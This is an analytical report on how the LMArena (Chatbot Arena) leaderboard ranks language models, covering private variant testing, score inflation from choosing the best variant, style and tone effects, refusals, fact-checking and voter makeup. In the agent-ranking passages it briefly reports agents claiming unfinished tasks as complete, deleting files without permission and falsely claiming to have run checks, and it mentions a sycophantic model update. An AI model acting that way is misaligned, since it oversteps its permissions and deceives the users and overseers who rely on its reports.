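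Arena's mix of prompts does change, with the share in languages other than English rising from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. But the researchers chose extreme win rates for their simulation, so it shows how retiring models could distort a ranking, not how much it had distorted Arena's. They also warned that retirements could split the models into groups with no battles between them, which would make scores from different groups impossible to compare. They did not show that this had happened, and Arena still counts retired models' old battles, which helps to link the groups.

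### The recommendations and later rule changes

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. Arena adopted one in full and replaced or rejected the others.

| Recommendation | Arena's current rules |
| --- | --- |
| Publish every variant's score permanently | Private variants' scores stay private |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time per developer | No fixed limit; developers may test several if the site has capacity |
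| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | No such balance required |
| Choose pairs that most reduce uncertainty | Roughly equal chances for public models, with exceptions |
| List all retired models | Public list since June 2025 |

LMArena made its first changes within months. In a mid-2025 revision of its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, the company stated that all developers may test multiple variants, and it introduced a public list of retired models. It also promised to publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard from 1 July, so that anyone could reproduce the scores.

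In its reply to the audit, Arena said that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel before release, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 new votes. On 18 September 2025, according to its changelog, Arena instead introduced a "preliminary" tag for every model that a developer had tested anonymously and then released. The tag stays until the model has "enough fresh votes", with no number given.

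The new rule covers more models than the promised one but is less precise. Readers can see from its tag that a score may change, but not whether the developer chose the model from two variants or from 27, so they can't judge how much luck may have helped. The tag also disappears once the model has enough votes, whereas the authors wanted a permanent record of all the variants.

Arena no longer lets developers withdraw a public model once its test has begun. Under its current rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena will publish the result. A developer can still withdraw an unreleased model.

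The rules on sampling have changed more. In July 2025 Arena improved the weighting that keeps frequently shown models from dominating the scores, which widened the margins of error. The weighting can't correct for a developer choosing its best variant, because the developer does so before the public score exists. It also doesn't give a rarely shown model the conversations it missed.

In the 30 April 2026 version of *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena wrote that public models typically have equal chances of appearing, but that it may show new and leading ones more often. The current version keeps the exception for user experience but no longer gives new and leading models as examples. Both versions require at least one public model in every battle, and two in at least 20% of battles. Private variants can therefore supply at most 40% of all answers, though a single developer could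 still supply most of those.

Some of the newer rules address the Llama 4 episode more directly than they address the audit. A developer that wants a score before a model's full release must now confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, and Arena removes the score if they differ. Arena had announced a policy change after the Llama 4 episode, before the audit appeared.

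### The same voters, but unequal lessons

The same voters rank every developer's models, but some developers learn more from them than others. Everyone can see the published scores. The conversations are more informative because a developer can use them to see which questions its model loses on and what the winning answers look like. A developer gets more of these conversations when its models appear in more battles and when it tests more private variants. Singh and colleagues report that Cohere's share of prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

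Public releases narrow this gap, but they arrive late. One release used in the audit, with about 106,000 battles, covered June to August 2024. The share of Russian prompts on the site rose from 8.8% in April of that year to 15.7% in December, so a developer relying on old releases would have studied a somewhat different group of users. Arena promised to publish its votes in full from July 2025 but made no such promise for the conversations. Outsiders could use the votes to check the ranking, but would learn little from them about why voters preferred an answer.

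The current rules may have widened the gap. In 2024 LMSYS promised to later release to the public any data it gave a developer. Arena now promises only to release portions of its data periodically, while it shares conversations with developers that test unreleased models. A developer that tests more variants can therefore expect to learn more.

If the votes pull models towards a common style, the pull should be strongest on developers with many battles and many private variants. A small laboratory that sees little beyond its own rank has less to learn from, though it can still train on publicly released data, as Nvidia did, or imitate the answers of the leading models. Even the large developers don't all learn from the same evidence, because each mostly sees how voters judged its own models, though both developers in a battle may receive the visitor's prompt.

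## How much choosing among private variants raises a score

A developer that tests many private variants and releases the top scorer will usually publish a higher score than a typical variant would have earned. Part of the gain is luck, because any score measured from a limited number of votes contains error. The rest comes from real differences in how much voters like the variants. Arena's organisers disagreed with the 2025 audit about the size of the gain, largely because the audit counted both parts as bias and the organisers counted only the luck.

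### The best of many noisy scores

If a developer enters 27 identical copies of a model under different aliases, their scores will scatter around the true value because each copy is tested with different visitors, prompts and opponents. Some will score too high by chance. If the developer publishes only the highest score, that score will almost certainly be above the true value.

Singh and colleagues prove that the highest score among two or more variants is, on average, higher than a single variant's score, for any kind of random error. Let F(x) be the chance that a single variant scores x or less. If the errors are independent, the chance that all N variants score x or less is F(x)^N, which is smaller than F(x) unless F(x) is 0 or 1. The highest score is therefore less likely than a single score to fall below any given level, so its average is higher.

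The gain depends mainly on how widely the scores scatter, usually measured by the standard error. If the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), about two thirds of measured scores fall within one standard error of the true value. The table shows how much the highest score among several equally strong variants would then overstate that variant's strength, on average.

| Equal variants tested | Overstatement in standard errors | Points, if the standard error is 10 | Points, after 3,000 votes per variant |
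| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 | 14 |

The audit attributed 27 private variants to Meta. If each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score among 27 equally good variants would be about 20 points too high on average, from luck alone. Testing 50 variants would add only two or three points.

The last column uses a standard error of 6.34 points, which Singh and colleagues calculated for 3,000 votes in evenly matched battles. Four times as many votes would halve it. They put the overstatement for 50 equal variants at 17.7 points, but their shortcut formula overestimates it for so few variants. Calculating the average exactly for a normal distribution gives 14 points.

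LMArena ran its own simulation, starting from real Arena data, and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Ties may explain part of the remaining difference, since the simpler calculation assumes that every vote picks a winner. The two sides' estimates of the gain from luck alone therefore differ by only a few points.

LMArena calls a boost of this size minimal. Its effect on battles is minimal, since a model with an 11-point lead wins 51.6% of decisive votes instead of 50%. The boost matters more for rank. Another 11 points would have lifted Claude Opus 5.5 from fifth place to third on the text leaderboard of 22 November 2026.

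Both sides agree that the overstatement also fades. Votes cast after the release played no part in the luck that got the variant chosen, so they pull the score back towards its true value. The more early votes stay in the calculation, the more slowly this happens. LMArena wrote that it used to announce a tested model once it had 2,000 votes "since the beginning of testing", which suggests that the early votes stayed in.

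Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good variants, each with 3,000 votes, and the winner keeps its 3,000 votes after release. Its score starts about 13 points too high. After 2,000 new votes, the number at which LMArena proposed to stop calling such a score "provisional", it would still be about 8 points too high. Reducing the error to about one point would take 27,000 new votes. LMArena's claim that the bias "vanishes rapidly" is therefore accurate for a popular model after some months, but less accurate at launch, when developers advertise the rank.

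### Identical copies on the live site

Singh and colleagues also tried this on Arena itself. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model that can interpret images, without telling the organisers that the copies were the same. They stopped at two to avoid taking more of the voters' time. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052.

LMArena objected that the paper had omitted the margins of error, which the May 2025 version includes. They are about 20 points either way for each copy. If these are the usual 95% margins, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and the difference between the two has a standard error of about 15. Two equally strong models would then differ by at least the observed 17 points in roughly a quarter of such tests.

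The gap is therefore ordinary noise, as LMArena said. It also fits the paper's statement that identical models can get different scores. LMArena replied that there was no evidence the rankings would differ, and its official ranks do take the margins of error into account. But anyone who read the list in order of score would have seen four other models between the two copies.

The developer gains less than the gap between the two scores. The best estimate of the model's true strength is about midway between them, so publishing the higher score would have added about 8 points. With errors of this size, a developer could expect to gain about 6 points by testing a second copy.

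### How few votes can decide first place

The top models are often almost tied, so a few points of luck can change the leader. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025), Huang, Shen and colleagues looked for small sets of votes whose removal would change the ranking. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking.

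Removing two votes from a set of 57,477 Arena votes moved one version of GPT-4 ahead of another into first place. In both votes, the version that moved up had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th. Such an upset counts heavily against the favourite because the Bradley-Terry formula assigns it a low probability.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, also analysed 57,477 Arena votes. They could change the leader by removing five selected votes or reversing three. They then applied a stricter test that required a model to overtake its neighbour by more than the margins of error, which took 13 times as many changes on average across their datasets.

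Both papers describe the worst case, in which someone picks exactly the votes that matter most. Removing two random votes would almost never change the leader. Other close contests are fragile in the same way. Huang and colleagues could change the top team in a basketball ranking by removing 17 of 109,892 games. Their result is a reason to distrust a narrow lead, but it doesn't mean the scores are unstable.

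### When the variants really differ

Developers have little reason to test identical copies, so their variants usually differ in training data or settings. Voters may truly prefer some variants to others. Singh and colleagues simulated this with a family of models whose true scores averaged 1,200. They generated battles for up to 50 variants, calculated each variant's score and recorded the highest.

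The May 2025 version of Singh and colleagues' paper gives two incompatible results for the simulated gain. The main text and an appendix report about 50 points from 20 variants, while a summary box reports about 100 points from only 10. The larger figure is probably left over from an earlier version, since LMArena disputed a gain of more than 100 points in its reply. Neither the NeurIPS abstract nor the conference slides give a figure for this gain, though the slides still present the live test and a second simulation with two developers. The 50-point figure is the better guide to their finding, but it follows from their assumptions and is not a measurement of Arena.

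LMArena's main objection was that the authors had arbitrarily chosen the variance, the amount by which the variants differ. *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's technical note on the simulation, argues that this choice entirely determines the result. The arithmetic supports this. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires their scores to have a standard deviation (typical distance from the average) of about 27 points, while a gain of 100 from 10 variants requires about 65. In the note, LMArena also objects that the simulation did not use the Bradley-Terry model. According to the May version, it did, but the spread is still an assumption.

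Arena calculated the private variants' scores, so it could settle much of the argument by publishing their typical spread without naming any developer.

The second half of the live test offers a little evidence. Cohere had two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both finalists for release, and each did slightly better on different benchmarks. The two versions scored 1,097 and 1,059 on Arena, with nine other models between them. Given their margins of error, two equally popular models would finish that far apart only about 3% of the time, so voters probably preferred one to the other. A 38-point gap would be typical of variants with a spread of around 30 points, which makes the 50-point result more believable than the 100-point one. But this is a single pair, and the authors describe the two scores as "the extreme ends", which may mean they reported the widest gap they saw.

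The spread also determines how much of the gain will last. If s is the standard deviation of the variants' true strengths, e is the standard error and c is the multiplier from the first table (2.00 for 27 variants), then on average

measured gain = c × √(s² + e²)

lasting share of the gain = s² / (s² + e²)

The next table applies this to 27 variants with 3,000 votes each.

| Spread of true strengths (points) | Average measured gain | Part due to luck | Part that lasts |
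| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| 5 | 16 | 10 | 6 |
| 10 | 24 | 7 | 17 |
| 20 | 42 | 4 | 38 |

As the variants become more different, the total gain rises and the part due to luck shrinks, because a variant that voters clearly prefer doesn't need luck to come first. Singh and colleagues call the whole gain "bias" and warn that it does not disappear with more votes. Arena replies in its note that they confuse random error with a real choice between models, and that "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job". Arena is right that the part of the gain that remains as votes accumulate is not a measurement error. In the bottom row of the table, the released model really is 38 points stronger with these voters than an average variant, and would win about 55% of decisive votes against one.

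### Choosing for the voters' taste

The value of the lasting gain depends on why voters prefer the chosen variant. If that variant makes fewer mistakes, people who never visit Arena benefit too. But when a developer uses Arena scores to choose between finalists of similar overall quality, it selects for whatever Arena's voters reward, which might be better answers to their favourite kinds of question or a friendlier tone.

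The released model is then closer to the voters' taste than a typical variant would be, even if the developer never trained it on votes.

If the variants are equally popular and one wins by chance, its style is no closer to what voters want than the others' styles are. Only the lasting part of the gain, which comes from real differences in popularity, can help make rival developers' models alike. The usual remedies for an inflated score, such as waiting for fresh votes, do not remove this part. It is also larger than the part due to luck unless the variants are nearly identical. Meta's 27 variants were probably not copies of one model, so if the company did choose among them by score, it was probably choosing mostly for what voters like.

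The lasting gain is real but can still be unfair to other developers, as Singh and colleagues showed in a simulation. Suppose developer A's variants average 1,200 points and developer B's average 1,215, both with a spread of 20. A tests 27 variants with enough votes to make luck negligible and releases the best one, which on average has 1,240 points. B doesn't know that it can test privately and releases a typical variant with 1,215. A ranks higher and voters prefer its model, although B probably had a better one that it never identified. If B had also tested 27 variants, its best would have averaged 1,255.

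If Arena published every variant's score, as the audit by Singh and colleagues proposes, readers could allow for luck, but the developer could still release the most popular variant. The audit also proposes a limit of three variants, which would give the developer fewer to choose from. With a spread of 20 points and 3,000 votes each, cutting the number of variants from 27 to three would reduce the lasting gain from about 38 points to 16. But the limit would apply only to variants tested at the same time, so a patient developer could still test 27 in nine batches.

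## What the votes reward in style and content

Visitors don't give reasons for their votes, but Arena can estimate how much particular features help an answer win by comparing winning and losing answers. Longer answers win more often, even after allowing for which model wrote them, and so do cheerful ones. Visitors usually vote against refusals, and their votes are only weakly related to accuracy.

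### Length and formatting

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control to explain why GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked surprisingly high in August 2024, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. LMSYS suspected that presentation was partly responsible.

Its method counts four things in each answer: tokens (the fragments of words in which models read and write), headings, passages in bold and lists. For each feature f, LMSYS expresses the difference between answers A and B as a share of their total:

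z = (f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B)

An answer of 40 tokens against one of 20 gives 0.33, while 520 tokens against 500 gives 0.02, although both differ by 20 tokens. LMSYS then puts the four features on a common scale and adds them to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

Each γ is the coefficient for one feature of style, and LMSYS estimates the coefficients together with the models' strengths, a and b. It can separate a model's strength from the effect of length because a model's answers are sometimes longer than its opponent's and sometimes shorter. If longer answers win more often than expected from the models' strengths, the length coefficient goes up, and models that usually write long answers lose points.

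LMSYS ran the calculation with all four features, with formatting alone and with length alone.

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

One unit in this formula equals about 174 Arena points. If LMSYS scaled the features in the usual way, by their standard deviation, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival gains about 43 points, enough for an otherwise equal model to win 56% of decisive votes. The same increase is worth about 5 points for lists, 4 for headings and 3 for bold text.

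LMSYS concluded that length is the dominant factor and formatting is secondary. The table supports a weaker conclusion, because the coefficient for lists more than triples when the calculation omits length. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so the effects of the two features are hard to separate. Adjusting for formatting alone also moved several models at least as far as adjusting for length alone.

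| Model | Ordinary rank | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-4o-latest (OpenAI) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini (xAI) | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Four of these models tied for sixth place in the ordinary ranking but ranged from fourth to eighteenth after adjustment. The leader stayed first. LMSYS wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but in its own figures the model was sixth both before and after the full adjustment, and rose only from fourth to third on hard prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second place to a tie for first on those prompts.

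LMSYS warned that its analysis is observational. A model that works through a reasoning problem step by step will write more and be right more often. Style control then attributes to length some of the votes the model earned by being right, and scores the model too low. LMSYS hoped to run randomised trials to settle this. A trial could, for example, show some visitors a long version of an answer and others a short version with the same content.

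On 26 August 2025 Arena noted that style affects votes differently when models search the web, and it went back to showing its search ranking without style control by default. Style control, which LMSYS had first published alongside the ordinary ranking, was therefore already the default for chat by then.

### Tone, and what the adjustment leaves in

In April 2025 the organisers noticed that recent models seemed more emotionally expressive than older ones and tested whether this won votes. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds emoji count and tone to the earlier features. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the chatbots' side of each conversation into five tones, from very negative (angry, sarcastic or strongly dismissive) to very positive (excited and very cheerful), with instructions to ignore the user's messages and the mood of the subject itself.

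| Tone of answer | Coefficient with length and formatting included | Coefficient without them | Share of wins against a neutral answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very positive | 0.029 | 0.042 | 64% |
| Positive | 0.015 | 0.026 | 59% |
| Neutral | −0.026 | −0.046 | – |
| Negative | −0.043 | −0.052 | 36% |
| Very negative | −0.003 | 0.001 | 54% |

Winning 64% of battles is equivalent to a lead of about 98 points, which would be very large on today's leaderboard. But the last column doesn't adjust for which models wrote the answers or how long they were. The coefficients adjust for both, and they are small compared with the 0.238 that LMArena found for length in the same calculation. Most of the raw advantage of cheerful answers therefore seems to come from something other than their cheerfulness.

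Emojis did not help once the calculation allowed for tone and formatting (their coefficient was −0.004). The experimental Llama 4 Maverick, whose answers were long and full of emojis, fell when LMArena adjusted for all these features. xAI's Grok-3 also fell, while Claude 3.7, which wrote more plainly, rose.

Very negative answers did better than neutral ones. LMArena suggests that they often came in reply to requests such as "Roast me", where the user had asked for harshness. A harsh answer can also be correct. LMArena's example of a very negative reply dismisses as nonsense a question about when Egypt was moved across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. Its example of a merely negative reply scolds the user for including a needless detail in a riddle, then gets the riddle wrong by answering seven sisters instead of one.

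Adding tone still leaves out much of what people mean by manner. A chatbot that opens with "What a wonderful question!" will probably count as positive. One that calmly tells a user that a bad business plan is sound may count as neutral, though it flatters the user more. Unwarranted confidence is as hard to detect, because a false statement can have the same length, layout and tone as a true one. Tone only partly captures warmth, since a sympathetic answer to someone in mourning need not be cheerful.

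The adjustment also changes only the published score, not the votes, which still favour long answers. A developer that trains on battles without correcting for length will teach its model that preference. Aiming at the adjusted score instead gives a developer less to gain from padding and relatively more from improving qualities that Arena does not count.

### When a chatbot refuses

Refusals make the vote partly a comparison of developers' values. A chatbot may refuse on the ethical grounds that a request is harmful or improper, or for a technical reason, such as being unable to open a link. Both kinds of refusal disappoint the visitor, but only an ethical one implies disapproval of the request.

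Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, used nearly 50,000 Arena battles to compare ethical refusals with technical ones. He trained a classifier on hand-labelled answers to distinguish them. Ethical refusals won significantly less often than both technical refusals and ordinary answers. Voters were more forgiving when the prompt was highly sensitive, such as a request about illegal activity, and when the refusal was detailed and specific to the request.

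These battles are inherently biased against refusals. The voter is the person who made the request and usually sees a refusal next to an answer that complied, while anyone the compliant answer might harm has no vote. One would therefore expect refusals to have a low win rate even if most people, asked in general terms, wanted chatbots to decline such requests.

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Mingqian Zheng and colleagues, 2025) varied the kind of refusal in a controlled study in which 480 participants judged 3,840 query-response pairs. Their impressions depended heavily on how the chatbot responded and hardly at all on the user's actual motive for asking. Partial compliance, which gives general information but omits actionable details, reduced negative impressions by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

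Zheng and colleagues also found that nine leading models rarely gave partially compliant answers by default, and that six reward models undervalued such answers. A developer that relies on a reward model may therefore miss a way of declining that people mind much less than a flat refusal. The participants were judging responses in a study, though, not choosing between two chatbots' answers to their own requests.

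Style control does not correct for any of this. LMSYS mentioned in 2024 that words associated with refusal could be added to the calculation, but they were not among its four features. Including them would require deciding whether refusal is a matter of style. Refusing a harmless question gives the user a worse answer, but a developer may want its model to refuse dangerous requests, and for that developer a score that penalises those refusals measures something other than quality.

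### Checking the facts

Visitors rarely have time to look up every statement in two answers, and many ask about things they don't know. On 14 July 2026 Arena introduced a ranking that combines visitors' votes with automated fact-checking.

Arena randomly samples battles and extracts the individual claims from both answers. It keeps claims that are objective, unambiguous and checkable on the web, such as a statement of the president's age, and discards claims like "The current president is doing a good job." AI agents then search for evidence and estimate the probability that each remaining claim is true. Arena adjusts these estimates using a set of claims whose truth it has already established.

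If p_A and p_B are the average probabilities for the two answers, the factual result of the battle is

y = 1 / (1 + e^−((p_A − p_B) / T))

A result near 1 is a clear win for A, and 0.5 is a tie. Arena sets the constant T so that these results vary as much as the human votes do. It then looks for the scores that best fit both kinds of result together, by minimising

(1 − w) × error on the votes + w × error on the factual results

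plus a small term that keeps the scores from becoming extreme. The weight w is 25%.

An answer with no checkable claims can't lose the factual comparison. If the other answer's claims are mostly true, the battle counts as a tie, and if they are false, the other answer loses. Arena relies on human votes to penalize models that avoid mistakes by giving no information.

Averaging also favours cautious answers. If one answer makes five claims with an average probability of 0.95 and another makes ten with an average of 0.85, the shorter answer wins on factuality. Yet the longer one probably contains eight or nine true claims to the other's five, along with one or two false ones. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) acknowledges that the check is more pedantic than an average person and does not always reflect what is most useful.

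By the launch, Arena had labelled more than 1.3 million claims from about 130,000 text battles. The average answer made five checkable claims, and 87% of the claims were true, or about two false claims for every three answers. Models did best on mathematics and worst on law and government.

Arena found only a weak positive correlation between models' scores for accuracy and their scores from votes. Knowing how much voters like a model therefore reveals little about how accurate it is. As the weight on factuality rises, the order changes in a fairly regular way by developer:

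| Developer | Change as factuality counts for more, July 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI, xAI (by then SpaceXAI) | Scores rise or stay level |
| Anthropic, Google | Scores fall or stay level |
| Meta (Muse Spark 1.1), Baidu (Ernie 5.1) | Scores fall heavily |

Most of the models that voters liked best lost points. This is to be expected, because any group chosen for leading on one measure will tend to look more ordinary on another that is only weakly related to it, just as the tallest people in a room are unlikely to be the fastest runners. A weak positive correlation means that voters lean slightly towards accurate models, so it doesn't support the idea that they prefer false answers. But a developer could still please voters without making its models much more accurate.

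Arena itself notes that a long answer full of facts may seem thorough and win the vote, even though each additional fact is another chance to be wrong. It presents the new ranking as a more direct remedy than style control because the ranking targets errors that attractive presentation might hide, rather than penalising the presentation. But at launch, readers had to select the new ranking under the leaderboard's filters, and the default text ranking still depended on votes.

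### Measures taken from agents at work

Arena now also ranks models without asking visitors to compare them. Since June 2026 it has published results from its Agent Mode, in which visitors give a model a whole job, such as writing a program or researching a question, and let it use tools. Arena recorded 160,480 such tasks in one week around the launch, about 26% of which involved writing or debugging code.

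Arena assigns the model for each session at random, so the more demanding users can't all end up with the same one. It then compares the average result for that model with the average across all models. If users confirmed success in 70% of one model's tasks and the average for all models was 60%, the model's effect would be 10 percentage points. The ranking at launch averaged five signals:

| Signal | What counted in June 2026 | Where the judgment comes from |
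| --- | --- | --- |
| Confirmed success | The user's last approval or disapproval of a task | User |
| Praise versus complaint | Whether praise outnumbers complaints in the user's messages | User |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepts the agent's fix after a correction | User |
| Bash recovery | How quickly the agent recovers from a failed command | Computer |
| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent calls a tool that does not exist | Computer |

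Three of the five signals still depend on whether Arena's visitors are pleased. These visitors are judging a piece of work and may have tried to use it, so their approval is more informative than a quick choice between two chat answers. But Arena found that agents occasionally leave part of a job undone and present it as complete, which it calls bluffing. A user who doesn't notice may still press the approval button.

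The signals have had flaws. Arena says that until 30 September, the steerability score measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after being corrected, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to pass. The bash score left out sessions in which nothing went wrong. Arena changed both scores to give models credit for avoiding errors. A developer that had tuned a model to the original signals would have been optimizing for something Arena didn't intend.

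The agent rankings order models very differently from the text table. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) for 22 November, based on more than a million sessions, has Claude Fable 5.2 first, 107 points ahead of the next model. Gemini 4 Carbon, which led the text table on the same day, is seventh. OpenAI has six of the top fifteen entries but none of the top fifteen for text.

Coding differs from everyday chat, so the change of order can't be attributed to the change of measure alone. User reactions may also have a large effect on the new order. Fable 5.2 comes second to Claude Sonnet 5.5 on task completion but leads it by 158 points on the whole index, so that lead must come from the other signals in the index, which are praise, steerability and the reliable use of commands.

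The Alignment Index of October 2026 is less a measure of popularity than other leaderboards are. It tracks unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive claims to have finished a task, which a satisfied user may never discover. Arena compared 27 models over 90,000 agent sessions and placed GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the best. Newer generations did better than older ones, but even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks that they had not.

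These rankings give developers a second target, which can conflict with the first on honesty. An agent that admits it left a job half done will do better on the Alignment Index but may get a complaint from its user. This will make a difference only if developers care about the index. It was less than two months old at the start of December 2026, and any such interest would show up in models trained after its release.

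Arena has also begun using the votes to train a reward model for its AutoEval service, which uses the model "in place of human votes" before applying the usual ranking method. As with Arena-Hard, the choice of automatic judge matters because AI judges have biases of their own. Arena reported in September 2026 that they prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do.

### Voters' taste and developers' choices

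Voters do reward substance. Caoui, an economist at the University of Toronto, estimated users' demand for chatbots and attributed 61% of the average user's gain from better models to improvements in intelligence, rising to 71% for coding. The evidence on length, tone and refusals suggests that some of the other 39% of the average gain may come from chatbots that write at length, sound pleased to help and comply with requests.

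These findings describe the voters. LMSYS would have found the same preference for long answers in those battles even if no developer had looked at the leaderboard. A model's success with voters also does not show how it acquired its style. GPT-4o-mini's style, for example, could reflect the taste of ChatGPT's users or of the people who wrote its training examples.

The increase in emotional expression that LMArena noticed in 2025 is closer to evidence of influence, since it moved over time in the direction voters favour. But LMArena mentioned it as an impression and did not measure it. Developers were also learning from their own users in that period, and OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o the same month.

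Arena found that models from nearly all developers had become more popular with voters over time, but only OpenAI's had also become steadily more accurate. The accuracy of Google's and Anthropic's models stayed about the same over the year to July 2026. A developer that followed only the votes might well produce models that gained popularity but not accuracy, but so might one that was concentrating on coding agents. OpenAI's gains in accuracy would be hard to explain if it had followed only the votes, because they reward accuracy so weakly.

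Of the developers, Anthropic least fits the simple account that they chase votes. By August 2024, it could see from LMSYS's published figures that plain presentation was lowering Claude 3 Opus's rank by about six places. In April 2025, Claude 3.7 was still subdued enough to rise when LMArena adjusted for style and tone. By July 2026, however, Arena described Anthropic's models as generally more popular with voters and OpenAI's newest as generally more accurate. Anthropic may have made its models' manner more appealing or improved their answers. Style control had also become the default in the meantime, which would have raised a plain-spoken model's rank even if the model hadn't changed.

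## Who votes, and how other groups of people judge

Arena's voters are unpaid volunteers who come to the site on their own. The company publishes a lot about what they ask but very little about who they are, so outsiders can't tell how closely they resemble other chatbot users. Several research teams and companies have run similar comparisons with people whose age, country or occupation they recorded. Their results suggest that a different group would rank closely matched models differently but would share some of the tastes of Arena's voters.

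### What the public data show about Arena's voters

Anyone can use the site for free, and most conversations end without a vote. The totals Arena reported in June 2026 work out to one vote for every eight or nine conversations. Audience figures, such as the 5 million monthly users in 150 countries Arena reported in January 2026, are therefore weak evidence of who votes.

In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 and found that the most active 1% of voters had cast 22% of them. They could tell voters apart only by network address, so an office full of people might count as one voter. According to *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024), Arena's quality checks do more to catch bots than to separate careful votes from careless ones.

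Language is the voters' best-documented trait. Singh and colleagues found that English fell from over 80% of prompts in 2023 to a little over half by January 2025. It was still slightly more than half in mid-2025, according to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*. The mix can change quickly. Chinese prompts rose from 5–7% in 2023 to 16.4% in March 2024, when Arena introduced a Chinese leaderboard, and were back at 6.2% by January 2025.

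*Whose Facts Count?* (2026) found a stronger skew toward English. In its sample of 600 conversations, 76.3% were in English, the language of an estimated 25.9% of internet users, and only one was in Hindi. It concludes that Arena ranks what English-speaking early adopters prefer. But the sample comes from a collection published in 2023 that contains no votes, so this description probably fits Arena's first users better than its current ones. The more recent figure for English is still about twice the language's share of internet users.

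The evidence on voters' occupations is indirect. Singh and colleagues say that Arena's users skew towards software developers, and LMArena classed about 26% of prompts in mid-2025 as coding. In one release of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned Star Trek and none mentioned Chaucer. This is consistent with a user base of programmers, though students and office workers also ask for code.

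*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) counted 11,650 users in 136 countries on the separate search tab. English made up 58.3% of the prompts, followed by Russian at 11.8% and Chinese at 7.0%. People who choose the search tab may differ from those who vote in the main text ranking.

The public data for the text ranking don't include voters' age, country, politics or occupation. LMArena's 2025 release of 140,000 battles records the conversation, the winner and the type of prompt, but nothing about the voter. LMArena says it never shares personal information. Withholding it protects voters, but it also means outsiders can't reweight the votes to match a real population, as pollsters do when their sample has too many young people.

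### A standard that rises with the field

The voters have also become harder to please. Chen and colleagues checked for this by tracking votes over time on 2,231 pairs of unchanged models, which were either downloadable models or dated versions that developers promise to keep fixed. The share of votes for "both are bad" averaged 17.1% over the whole period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the fourteen pairs that voters judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share went from 15.5% to 23.3%, with an increase in every pair.

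From January to August 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend, and the margin of error allows for a change of at most about 2 percentage points in either direction. Over the same months, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points.

Chen and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model. A voter sees two answers of quality q_A and q_B and has a minimum standard r:

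"both are bad" if the higher of q_A and q_B is below r

otherwise, the better answer wins

Suppose answer A is worth 6 and answer B is worth 5. A voter with a standard of 4 picks A. If the standard rises to 7, the same voter rejects both answers but still thinks A is better. The formula doesn't guarantee that the models keep the same order in the remaining votes, because the battles that voters now reject might be unusual. The order held in the 2024 data. The evidence for 2023 is weaker, since the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9 points in the first months, when few people voted and the site had only a few early models.

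"Both are bad" votes rose by 1.30 points a month even on easy English prompts with a single question, so harder questions don't explain the trend. They also rose by 1.90 points a month among voters whom the researchers could follow for at least a month, so a change in who was voting doesn't explain it either. Newcomers were also stricter from their first vote, by 1.25 points for each month later they arrived.

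The rise appears in all seven of the most common languages and for 17 of the 18 models with enough votes to check. When Chen and colleagues subtracted the monthly changes seen in other models' battles, the average trend for a model shrank from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. This is good evidence that the trend comes from a standard voters share rather than from separate disappointments with particular models.

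The most likely reason is that people get used to better chatbots. A typical model on the site in August 2024 would have scored about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, yet voters rejected both answers about as often at the end (20.6%) as at the start (19.4%). The study can't rule out other influences that grew over the same months. It also can't distinguish higher standards from closer reading, which would expose more flaws in the same answer.

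A rising standard can still affect scores, because some rankings, including the one that Chen and colleagues calculated, count "both are bad" as half a win for each model. If the stronger model wins two thirds of decisive votes, and decisive votes fall from 64% to 50% of all votes, its lead shrinks from about 75 points to 58, but the order stays the same.

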